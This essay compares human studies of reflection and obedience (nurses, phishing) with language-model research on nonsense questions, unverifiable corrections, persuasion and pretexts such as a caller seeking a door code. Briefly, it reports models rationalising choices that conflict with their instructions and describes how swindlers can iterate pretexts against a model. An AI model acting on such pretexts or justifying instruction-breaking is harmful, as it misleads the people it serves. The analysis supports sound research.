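About half of the nurses who obeyed said later that they hadn't noticed the overdose. The classical account fits them well, since a moment's attention to the label would have revealed the problem. The rest had noticed it and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. These nurses gave the order some thought but judged it by their belief that doctors know about doses, as the coherence account would predict. That belief is usually true, but it didn't help here because the caller was not the doctor he claimed to be.

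The nurses also had practical reasons to obey. They said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. A nurse who thought carefully about the call might have concluded that it was probably genuine and that refusing would cause trouble.

In another hospital, 33 nurses and student nurses read a description of the same situation, and 31 said they would refuse. The difference between the two groups does not necessarily show that people overestimate their own courage, because the second group consisted mostly of students and had no impatient doctor on the phone. The written description also drew their attention to the maximum dose, which half of the nurses who obeyed had never noticed.

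Rank and Jacobson (1977) got a very different result. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, using the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the drug. Both studies were small, but the difference between 21 out of 22 and 2 out of 18 is too large to be due to chance.

Extra thought is only one possible explanation, and neither study measured how much the nurses thought. The nurses in the second study knew what too much Valium does to a patient, so they didn't have to rely on the doctor's judgment. They could also ask someone else. The effect of the doctor's familiar name is less clear, because it might have made the order more credible or the doctor easier to question. Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, and eleven years had passed since the first study was published,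 so we can't tell from their result which difference mattered most.

In a more recent experiment, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated child in an emergency. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug for the heart rhythm, and half of the teams followed the order despite having medical knowledge and working in a group. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

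| Study | Who gave the order | What staff could judge it by | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues | Unknown doctor, by telephone | A label on an unfamiliar drug | 21 of 22 nurses |
| Rank and Jacobson | Known doctor's name, by telephone | Knowledge of the drug, and colleagues | 2 of 18 nurses |
| Delaloye and colleagues | Senior doctor in the room | Medical training, and teammates | 24 of 48 teams |

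The studies also differ in how much time people had. A nurse who gets a phone order for Valium can take a minute to find a colleague, but a team with a child in danger may feel it can't stop to argue.

### Sorting emails in the laboratory

Phishing emails impersonate a bank, an employer or someone else the reader trusts to get passwords or money. They often combine a claim of authority with a reason to hurry, much like Dr Smith's call. Unlike a telephone call, an email stays on the screen, so a careful reader can check the sender's address or where a link leads.

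Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 people to sort phishing emails from legitimate ones and take the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and other tests. People with lower CRT scores were more susceptible to fraud, as were those who seek out exciting experiences. Jones and colleagues call both effects modest. Participants who were asked to answer more quickly made more mistakes.

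Both findings resemble those for headlines and have the same limitations, since CRT scores partly reflect general ability and hurried people may read less. However, the researchers recorded how often people mistook legitimate emails for phishing, so their data can be used to distinguish good judgment from general suspicion.

The task differs from ordinary life mainly in that the instructions told participants to look for fraudulent emails, so they didn't have to become suspicious on their own. People taking the CRT get no such warning about the tempting answers. If the CRT measures a readiness to doubt without being prompted, as the second attempts in the study by Meyer and colleagues suggest, sorting tasks may understate how much that readiness helps at work.

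But an office worker with a full inbox may give each email so little attention that a habit of careful thinking makes little difference. Researchers could find out by giving the CRT to a company's staff and then sending them fake phishing emails over the following months without saying when.

### Phishing emails in an ordinary inbox

In *Out Phishing* (2025), Scott Currie, head of information security at UC San Diego Health, told HealthTech that successful attacks are inevitable. The organisation has about 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month, half of which a filter blocks. HealthTech estimates that even a 99.9% successful filter could let through roughly 15,000 malicious emails a month.

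On those figures, the average employee receives about 650 emails a month, and fewer than one of them is malicious. Suppose an employee judged emails as well as David judges headlines, recognising 80% of the fraudulent ones and 80% of the genuine ones. That would be a respectable score in a laboratory, but at work the employee would reject about 130 genuine emails a month and catch about one fraudulent email every two months. Nobody could do their job like this, so employees have to trust most of the emails they receive, as Levine's theory describes.

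In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran an eight-month randomised trial at the same organisation, sending ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. They examined the mandatory annual security course and "embedded" training, which teaches people about phishing as part of the simulated attacks.

Neither kind of training did much good. Mirian told KPBS, in *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work* (2025), that employees who had just finished the annual course were as likely to click as those who had taken it up to a year before. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that training reduced failures by only 1.7% overall. With so many participants, the trial would probably have detected any large benefit.

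The trial is weaker evidence on whether thinking protects people, because many employees gave the training little thought. HR Dive reports that about three-quarters spent a minute or less on the training page and a third closed it without engaging with the material. The researchers also assigned people only to training, and people who know all the warning signs may still not look for them in the next email. A test of deliberation would have to change what people do when an email arrives, for example by delaying every link to an unfamiliar site for ten seconds.

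Over the trial's eight months, 56% of staff clicked on at least one malicious link, more than a quarter failed at least twice, and nearly 10% failed three or more times, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research: Awareness Training Shows Common Failures*. If everyone received all ten emails, these figures imply that staff clicked on roughly one email in ten.

At that rate, an attacker doesn't need an especially careless victim. If 20 employees receive the same email and each has a 10% chance of clicking, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one will. If more careful thinking halved each person's risk, a far larger improvement than the training achieved, the attacker would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one click. Halving the risk helps each individual a great deal, but an organisation in which one stolen password can cause serious damage also needs protection that still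 works after someone clicks.

### Thinking and checking

Thinking seems to help when the request contains something wrong that the target can recognise. The people who sorted emails could see the whole message, and they made fewer mistakes when they had more time. The nurses who missed the overdose could have found it on the label. Thinking helps much less when the target can't check the key fact, such as whether a stranger is really in a rush. People may believe a convincing pretext, like a plausible false headline, however long they think about it.

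Someone who can't judge a claim may still be able to check it. If a nurse had rung the hospital's switchboard and asked for Dr Smith, it wouldn't have mattered how convincing the caller sounded. An employee who gets an urgent request for payment can likewise call the manager on a number they already have. Thinking matters here mainly because people have to realise that a check is worth making. An organisation can remove that requirement by making the check routine, as the email filter does when it blocks millions of messages before anyone reads them.

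A routine double check is weaker when the second person relies on the first. On many hospital wards, two nurses are supposed to check each drug before a patient receives it. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) reports that nurses observed in a children's hospital made the second check independently only 30% of the time. If each nurse misses half of the errors, and one nurse's misses are independent of the other's, a quarter of the errors will reach the patient, compared with half if the second nurse simply trusts the first.

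## What the human findings predict for language models

Companies now use language models to answer customers, read email and change account details, so models face pretexts much as nurses and office workers do. Many of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reflection helps people reject implausible claims, so the human findings seem to predict that reasoning models will reject implausible pretexts.

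This inference leaves out the conditions under which reflection helps. Thinking should expose a false claim only if something prompts the reasoner to check it, and the reasoner has knowledge that conflicts with it and is trying to be accurate. Half of the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith could have spotted the overdose, but nothing made them look at the label. People who explained nonsense about quantum fields did look closely, but knew too little physics to see the problem. And a partisan who knows enough to doubt a flattering story may use the time to find reasons to believe it.

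Correlations with Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores come from comparing different people, who also differ in knowledge and ability. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model has the same weakness, because their training also differs. Running the same model with its reasoning switched on and off avoids this problem and is the closest counterpart to the deadline experiments.

### Whether anything triggers a check

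Early models often failed to use facts that they could state when asked directly. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 fifty questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. It accepted the assumption in 72% of cases and corrected it in 26%, although it gave the necessary fact every time when asked separately. With an added instruction to think carefully and check for untrue assumptions, it answered 58% correctly. Its successor GPT-4 accepted only 8% of the assumptions without any such instruction.

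Later models can still miss an error when their task isn't to find it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source gave an estimate of 75% with a margin of error of 0.03 points, which is impossible with a sample of 2,400. When asked to review this claim in isolation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the problem every time. In the chat, it questioned claims of this kind in its written reasoning in only 15% of trials, and in 65% of those trials it endorsed the source anyway.

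The comparison is a little unfair, but also informative, because the review instructions told the model to look for statistical problems, much as the phishing experiments told people to look for fraud. The model could recognise the error but usually didn't look for it. The four models that Pradhan and Goley ran with and without reasoning gave impossible statistics about as much weight as valid ones in both conditions.

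A general instruction to think carefully made little difference, but a checklist of the kinds of error to look for had more effect on some models. The scale for reliance on the suspect source runs from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the suspect source's figure). With the checklist, Opus's reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Since the drop was about twice as large for the impossible statistics, Opus seems to have both judged better and doubted more, like the careful readers in the pooled headline data, although Pradhan and Goley call the change blanket scepticism. In two of the six models, however, the checklist increased reliance on both kinds of statistics.

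### Claims that no amount of thinking can check

Large models have more general knowledge than most people. A model trained on much of the internet should easily recognize that a story about a court removing a president is false, though it may misjudge true news from after its training ended, which can look just as implausible. But a pretext usually depends on a particular fact, such as who is calling, that is not in any training data.

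Suppose a landlord uses a language model to answer the phone. A caller claims to be a tenant and asks for the door code. Nine out of ten people who make this request are honest, so the prior odds of honesty are 9 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, we update these odds on what the caller says by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an honest caller is to say it as a dishonest one.

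If honest and dishonest callers say the same thing equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of honesty stay at 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Longer reasoning should not change that probability, so a model that becomes more suspicious or more trusting has made a mistake.

Suppose the caller also asks which neighbours are away this weekend, and dishonest callers ask this ten times as often as honest ones. The odds that the caller is honest fall to 9 × 1/10, or 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 47%. Thinking helps here because a model that misses why the question matters will stay at 90%.

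A check can change the probability that a caller is honest much more than a clue can. Suppose the model offers to text the code to the phone number on the tenant's file, and 95% of honest callers accept but only 5% of dishonest ones do. The table shows the probability that the caller is honest after accepting or declining, if it was 90% before the offer.

| What the model learns | Odds of honesty | Probability of honesty |
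|---|---|---|
| The caller says what anyone would say | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The caller asks which neighbours are away | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| The caller accepts a text to the number on file | 171 to 1 | 99.4% |
| The caller refuses the text | 0.47 to 1 | 32% |

The right response also depends on how much harm would follow if the claim were false. At odds of 9 to 1 that the caller is honest, giving out the code is worthwhile only if letting in an intruder is less than nine times as bad as leaving a tenant outside. A burglary is surely worse than that, so the model should refuse to give out the code even though the caller is probably honest. Reasoning can therefore improve the model's decision by drawing attention to the harm or to a safer way of helping, even if it doesn't improve the model's judgment of honesty. Because a model may refuse on account of the possible harm alone, a refusal doesn't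 show that it detected a pretext.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) studied how seven models respond to claims they can't check. A simulated user told each model that its answer to an exam question was wrong, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. In some conversations the user cited a textbook without reporting what it said. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Telling GPT-6 Luna to change its answer only for good reasons made it less likely to give in, whether the user was right or wrong, but no better at telling the two apart.

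Exam questions are easier than door codes in one respect, because a model can work through the question again. A second experiment, closer to the landlord's problem, had the models handle customer support. Their instructions allowed them to change an account's email address only when a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and they made it for at least 98% of confirmed customers. They only had to follow a rule that relied on a check made elsewhere, without judging whether anyone's story was true.

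### What the reasoning is trained to do

A reasoning model may notice a problem with a task and still carry on, because developers train it mainly to complete tasks. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, pointed out the gap in 47% of cases. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 17%, though its responses were about 16 times as long. Reasoning models often noticed early that something was missing, but then kept guessing what the user had meant.

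This is not true of every reasoning model, since OpenAI's o1 pointed out the gap in 56% of cases. If most training problems have an answer, training rarely rewards a model for objecting to the question, which would explain the failure. A model with the same habit might write that a caller's story is odd but still give out the door code.

Training can also improve one kind of judgment much more than another. Pradhan and Goley tested versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of its reasoning training. The gap between how much the model relied on sensible research methods and how much it relied on irrelevant jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the same gap for valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. A model that practices on problems with reliable numbers learns to reason from numbers but doesn't learn to check whether they are possible.

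A model's reasoning may even serve to justify a conclusion it has already reached. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models that had learned through reinforcement to make choices that conflicted with their instructions increasingly wrote reasoning that justified those choices. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied three small open models on multiple-choice questions. When a model was confident of an answer beforehand, its written reasoning tended to support that answer and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The coherence account would predict this, though larger models with longer reasoning may correct themselves more often.

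### Laziness, reading and familiar puzzles

Pennycook and Rand use "lazy" to mean avoiding mental effort. Reasoning models often have the opposite problem. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 thought for several minutes and answered 2. A reasoning model that accepts an absurd pretext may well have thought at length, but about how to carry out the request rather than about the pretext.

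Extra time may have helped people in the headline experiments partly by letting them read the headlines properly. A model processes every word of a message even when it answers immediately, so turning on its reasoning may help it less than extra time helps people.

The CRT is also a poor measure of reflection in models. The bat-and-ball problem and its answer appear all over the internet, and a model trained on them has no tempting first answer to override. Hagendorff and Fabi tried to avoid this by writing 150 new variants. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 87% of them, while GPT-4 got nearly 99% right. But a high score doesn't show that a model reflected, because in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), ChatGPT models solved most problems of this kind even when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

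Models can also make mistakes when a question resembles a familiar one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known puzzles so that the answer was obvious. Models often gave reasoning that fit the original puzzle, and they did better when the wording no longer resembled it. Newer models did better overall, but the problem remains. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models were given questions that looked like riddles but had no trick, and they looked for a clever answer about half the time.

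The same thing could happen with pretexts. A model might reject a famous scam because it recognises the wording, then accept the same scam in a new form. It might also refuse an honest request that sounds like the scam. A test that uses only well-known scams would overestimate how much the model's reasoning protects it.

Swindlers can also practise on a model more easily than on people. Trying a story on one nurse teaches them little about the next, and the nurse may warn colleagues. With access to the landlord's model, or one like it, they can try hundreds of versions of a story and use the one that works. They will soon stop asking about absent neighbours, and the model will have fewer clues to reason about.

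### An early test of the comparison

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether findings about human deliberation carry over to models. They chose six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse. They predicted that reasoning would also worsen models' performance, but only where the cause of the human problem applied to models too. They compared models' direct answers with their answers under chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering.

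Three tasks met that requirement, in their view. The first was to judge whether a string of letters follows the hidden rules behind a set of examples, which people often do better by intuition. The second was to recognise a face, which is hard to describe in words. In the third, a tempting general rule had exceptions, and explaining the examples led people to rely too much on the rule.

Reasoning makes people do worse on the other three tasks for reasons that seemed not to apply to models. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction, but the models were already poor at noticing it. People judge the tilt of a glass of water better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but models have no experience of holding a glass. And people choose worse flats when they deliberate over more details than they can remember,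 but a model can refer back to the whole list.

| Task | Did the human finding carry over? | Example, direct answer → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden letter rules | Yes, in 7 of 8 models | GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4% correct |
| Faces | Yes, in all 6 models | GPT-4o: 64.0% → 51.2% correct |
| Rules with exceptions | Yes, in all 3 models | GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 rounds to learn the labels |
| Contradictions | Not overall, but some models did worse | GPT-4o: 53.2% → 93.9% correct |
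| Tilted glasses | No clear change | GPT-4o: 38% → 40% correct |
| Choosing a flat | No, in 3 of 4 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 81% → 95% correct |

The results for the first three tasks are impressive, since most people expected reasoning to help. The paper's largest drop, 36 points on the letter task, comes from comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o, which differ in more than reasoning, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence.

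The results for the other three tasks fit the theory less well. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model at spotting contradictions without reasoning, but it did worse with reasoning on two of the three sets of statements. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse at choosing flats with reasoning, mainly because it then often failed to give an answer. Liu, Geng and colleagues wrote in their 2024 abstract that reasoning maintained or improved performance on these three tasks, but in the published version (2025) they called the effects "mixed". They also acknowledge that they had to adapt the tasks for models, and that this may have removed whatever makes thinking harmful.

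Later studies support the general idea, but they also show that the effects of reasoning vary by task. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) built on the result for hidden letter rules, predicting that reasoning would also change models' scores on implicit bias tests if those tests depend on similar statistical learning. Reasoning did reduce bias in some cases, but the experiments also found important limits to this explanation. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out what people meant in social situations, but it sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer on other questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning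 reduced the failures, which suggests that length was part of the problem.

None of this tests the inference about pretexts. Liu and colleagues studied tasks on which thinking harms people, whereas thinking usually helps people reject absurd headlines. Their method still applies, because it involves asking why thinking helps or harms people before expecting the same effect in a model.

### Predictions that could fail

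Another human finding is that people are less likely to take "some" to mean "some but not all" when they have something to remember. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) predicts the same for language models. It usefully specifies in advance that the prediction is wrong if a memory load changes the models' readings by less than 3 percentage points.

Researchers could test predictions about pretexts by giving the same model true and false pretexts, with its reasoning switched on and off. As with headlines, they would need true ones to measure discrimination ability (d′). The false pretexts would need to contain at least a faint clue that they are false, because otherwise the model would have no way to tell them from true ones.

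| Prediction | Human finding behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning raises d′ more for pretexts that conflict with common knowledge than for plausible ones | Reflective people reject implausible headlines but not plausible ones | d′ rises as much for plausible pretexts |
| If a model has false background information, reasoning makes it accept more false pretexts that fit | Time to think moved people who rejected climate change further from the truth | Reasoning leaves acceptance unchanged or lowers it |
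| Asking a reasoning model whether a pretext is true before it acts raises d′ | Half of the obedient nurses never noticed the dose on the label | d′ is the same without the question |
| A way to verify the caller raises d′ more than longer reasoning does | Ringing the switchboard would have exposed Dr Smith | Longer reasoning helps as much |

The prediction about asking first is probably the most likely to fail as models improve, since GPT-4 already corrected most false assumptions without being told to look for them. The prediction about verification is the least likely to fail, because better reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from the conversation.

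## Tests of language models

Most tests of this kind give models only falsehoods, such as questions that make no sense or arguments for a wrong answer. They show how often a model goes along with something false, but rarely how often it would reject something true. Few involve pretexts, so most of the evidence comes from tasks that resemble a pretext.

### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev created BullshitBench to test whether models challenge incoherent questions or answer them. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* gives the example of a question about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases under heavy load. "Pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach, so the term doesn't apply to databases. A person who knew little about computing might take the phrase for a technical term, but the mistake is harder to excuse in a large model, because it can explain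 what each word means.

Gostev publishes the questions and scores of *BullshitBench v2* online under the name petergpt. The benchmark has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a framework that sounds plausible or applying a real mechanism where it can't work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every answer. An answer gets 2 if it clearly rejects the question's premise, 1 if it raises a problem but still goes along with the premise, and 0 if it treats the nonsense as valid.

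Arena, a site that ranks AI models, analyzed 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Depending on the configuration, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. The table compares earlier and later models from three developers.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
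| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% |

OpenAI's and Google's scores tripled or quadrupled, which does not fit Arena's conclusion that the two companies have not improved much. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 11 points lower, at 37%, but the test has only 100 questions, so the drop could be due to chance. Anthropic's improvement is recent too. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

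In May 2026, petergpt added scores for the chat version of GPT-5.5. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the benchmark's first version, which has 55 questions on general subjects, it clearly rejected only 8 (15%) and accepted 27 (49%). A model's score therefore depends a good deal on the kind of nonsense in the questions, and a high score on these may not carry over to others. Developers have released newer models since May, so these figures may understate what the best models can now do.

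### What switching on reasoning changes

Arena found that models that reasoned longer did not reliably reject more nonsense, and that switching on reasoning lowered the score in several model families. But the chart for the second finding includes only models that got worse, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, uses Gostev's published data to compare each of 25 models at different reasoning levels. Reasoning helped 8 models, harmed 11 and made no significant difference to 6. An 11-to-8 split could easily occur by chance. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models gained 0.04 points on average, while OpenAI's lost 0.09, Google's lost 0.10 and Moonshot's lost 0.27.

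Orbis also reports an average gain of 0.043 for the seven Claude models and an average loss of 0.037 for the other 18. Across all 25 models, the average loss is about 0.015, which is less than 1% of the scale. Reasoning therefore made almost no difference overall, and these results don't show that it generally protects models from nonsense or makes them more gullible.

Gostev and Orbis explain the losses differently. Arena's analysis suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve any problem they are given, so a model with more time works harder on its answer but doesn't check more carefully whether it should answer the question at all. This fits DeepSeek-R1's long but uncritical responses to maths problems with a missing number.

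Ashita Orbis suspects that the grading affected the scores. The instructions tell the three judges to consider whether the answer dominates the pushback, so a long response that includes pushback can score worse than a short one. When reasoning made a model's responses longer, its score fell by an average of 0.114, and when reasoning made them shorter, its score rose by 0.040.

This is weak evidence that the losses come from the grading. A model that accepts a false premise has more to write about than one that rejects it, so accepting the nonsense could cause the extra length. The extra length is also small enough that it would rarely cause a grader to miss an objection. For the models other than Claude, reasoning added an average of 155 characters, or about two lines, and most of these models' responses ran to several thousand characters.

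One of Orbis's own examples fits Gostev's explanation better. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered a nonsensical legal question by saying there was "zero attributable elasticity", and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and based its answer on several psychological and legal theories, and all three judges gave it 0. Orbis sees a deeper understanding in the second response, but someone who read it would probably think the question made sense.

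### Noticing and objecting

Orbis also criticizes the benchmark for measuring whether a model objects rather than whether it notices a problem. When asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response 0, the same grade as a model that noticed nothing.

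To see how often this happens, Orbis searched the 3,242 responses that counted as accepting nonsense for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 (6%). A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" and "analogy" matched about 25%, but those words were more common in responses that accepted the nonsense than in those that rejected it, so they are poor evidence that a model detected the nonsense.

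Giving half marks to the 6% would raise OpenAI's average only from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The strict grading also makes sense for a model that handles requests, because an objection doesn't help if the model then grants the request. The distinction matters more to a developer, who would fix a model that fails to detect problems differently from one that detects them but proceeds.

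The judges are another possible source of error. Orbis found that they disagreed at least slightly on 30% of the responses, and that two standard measures of their agreement fell just short of the levels researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both a judge and the top scorer in Arena's analysis, so its grades could have been biased. However, it graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did (by 0.045), whereas GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models higher than the others did (by 0.261). These biases are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

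A more serious problem is that every question in the benchmark is nonsense, so a program that replied "this question makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score. Like a survey that shows people only false headlines, the benchmark can't separate discrimination ability (d′) from response bias (c).

Suppose the test also had 100 unusual but sensible questions, and three hypothetical models gave the results in the next table.

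| Model | Nonsense rejected | Sensible questions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 95% | 2.99 | −0.15 |
| B | 91% | 40% | 1.09 | +0.80 |
| C | 48% | 99% | 2.28 | −1.19 |

BullshitBench would rank A and B equally, far ahead of C. But C is much better than B at telling nonsense from sense, and B would be infuriating to use. The leading models routinely answer ordinary questions, so none of them can object to questions in general as readily as B does. They might still object too readily to a sensible question that contains a rare technical term or an unfamiliar combination of ideas. *The Riddle Riddle* found that models looked for a trick about half the time when there was none, which suggests that such false alarms do happen.

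The same gap affects the comparisons of reasoning settings. If reasoning raises a model's score, the model may have become better at recognising nonsense or just more inclined to object, and if reasoning lowers the score, the model may have become more gullible or just less dismissive. Gostev could tell which explanation is right by adding sensible questions written in the same style.

### Prompts that need no reasoning

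*DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell when there is nothing to solve. DNR stands for "Don't Reason", and the benchmark's 150 prompts are easy for people but hard for many prominent models. Its data page lists five categories of prompt: imaginary references, indifferent, maths, redundant and unanswerable. The models' failures include inventing references and writing very long responses to problems with no solution.

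When a prompt refers to something it doesn't include, the sensible response is to ask for it. A model that invents the missing material instead is like one that fills the gaps in a caller's story. Hashemi and colleagues attribute such failures to excessive reasoning.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the same weakness on a larger scale in *AbstentionBench*, using questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. They concluded, in the paper's full title, that reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". Such questions resemble pretexts that a model can't check, because the right response to either may be to say that there isn't enough information. However, neither benchmark involves anyone trying to deceive the model, and an unanswerable question lacks the reason to answer that a pretext supplies.

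### Profound-sounding sentences

The first studies of how language models respond to nonsense used material from psychology. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested GPT-4 and several other models on the three kinds of statement that Pennycook and colleagues had used with people: mundane remarks, motivational quotations and pseudo-profound bullshit. The models' ratings correlated with people's for all three kinds, so the models could tell the kinds apart to some extent. But most models rated the statements as more profound than people did.

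GPT-4 overrated all three kinds of statement, which looks like a general tendency to rate statements highly. Most of the other models overrated the meaningless statements in particular, which suggests that they were worse at recognising them as meaningless. Tk-Instruct underrated everything, including the motivational quotations, so a test made up only of meaningless statements would have made it look like the best model at recognising them. The paper suggests that Tk-Instruct's fine-tuning (additional training for particular tasks) may have made it too cautious.

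Newer prompting techniques made no significant difference to the ratings. The paper attributes this to the need for knowledge of the world to recognise pseudo-profound sentences, which a different prompt can't supply. This seems doubtful, because a sentence such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is easier to see through without specialist knowledge than a claim about databases is. The paper also suggests that the models lacked a control process for noticing when words don't fit together. That was reasonable in 2023, but developers have since trained models to reason at length, and these ratings don't show how such models would perform.

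The human ratings may also be the wrong standard, because participants found some depth in the meaningless sentences. A model that matched them exactly would still rate nonsense as somewhat profound. The study therefore shows only that these models rated the sentences as more profound than the average participant did.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

The best evidence that reasoning protects models comes from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study in which seven models tried to change one another's answers. One part used exam questions with four possible answers, limited to those the target model had first answered correctly. The researchers showed the target another model's argument for a particular wrong answer and counted how often it adopted that answer.

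Three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) could run with their reasoning on or off, so each could be compared with itself. Switching on the target's reasoning reduced wrongful persuasion by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the target saw only the argument, and by 10.4 points when it also saw the reasoning the persuader had written beforehand.

Seeing the persuader's reasoning made targets switch more often, by an average of 21 points. The reduction may have been larger in this case simply because there were more mistakes for the target's own reasoning to prevent. The persuader's reasoning may also have given a careful target more material in which to find the flaw. The averages can't separate these explanations.

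Zhao and colleagues also told models without a reasoning mode to think step by step. This reduced persuasion only slightly, less than a trained reasoning mode did, so training a model to think usefully seems to matter more than telling it to think.

To learn why the persuader's reasoning was so effective, the researchers replaced it with other material. The next table shows how often the target gave in. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

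| What the target saw besides the argument | Persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Real reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points and padding raised it by 16, so about four-fifths of the effect required no reasoning. Repeating the conclusion worked better than real reasoning. These results resemble the popular version of the copying-machine experiment. They are better supported, though only for language models from 2025 and earlier.

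The content of the reasoning still made some difference. Targets were less likely to give in with reasoning from a different model than with none, presumably because that reasoning often contradicted the argument. So the targets processed the text well enough to detect a conflict, but they were poor at detecting when a text offered no support for its conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by measuring its attention, the weight a model gives to each token when it produces the next one. In the final layer, tokens that stated the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as tokens that explained it. When the researchers hid the key tokens, the model was no longer persuaded. But hiding a conclusion also hides the answer that the model is supposed to adopt, so even a model that weighed arguments perfectly would stop being persuaded. The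 researchers acknowledge that the analysis can't establish a cause.

Models gave in more readily on matters of opinion, where they could support, oppose or be neutral about a claim. Such claims have no correct answer, which fits the idea that thinking helps when the reasoner knows something that conflicts with the claim.

### Better judgment or a firmer first answer

Every argument in the exam part of the study supported a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have done perfectly, just as a program that rejects everything would on BullshitBench. The lower persuasion rates could mean that reasoning helped the targets recognise bad arguments, or that it made them less likely to change their answers, however good the argument.

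Zhao and colleagues told target models to examine the logic and evidence of each message and to look for unsupported claims. This instruction reduced persuasion in several models, but the researchers concede that it too can stop a model from learning something true. A similar instruction had this effect on GPT-6 Luna in the work by Basta and colleagues, who did include correct challenges.

Wan and colleagues found confirmation bias in small models' written reasoning, which makes the second explanation more plausible. A model that tends to defend its first answer would appear to show good judgment in the persuasion study, where its first answer was always correct, but it would also resist correction if that answer were wrong.

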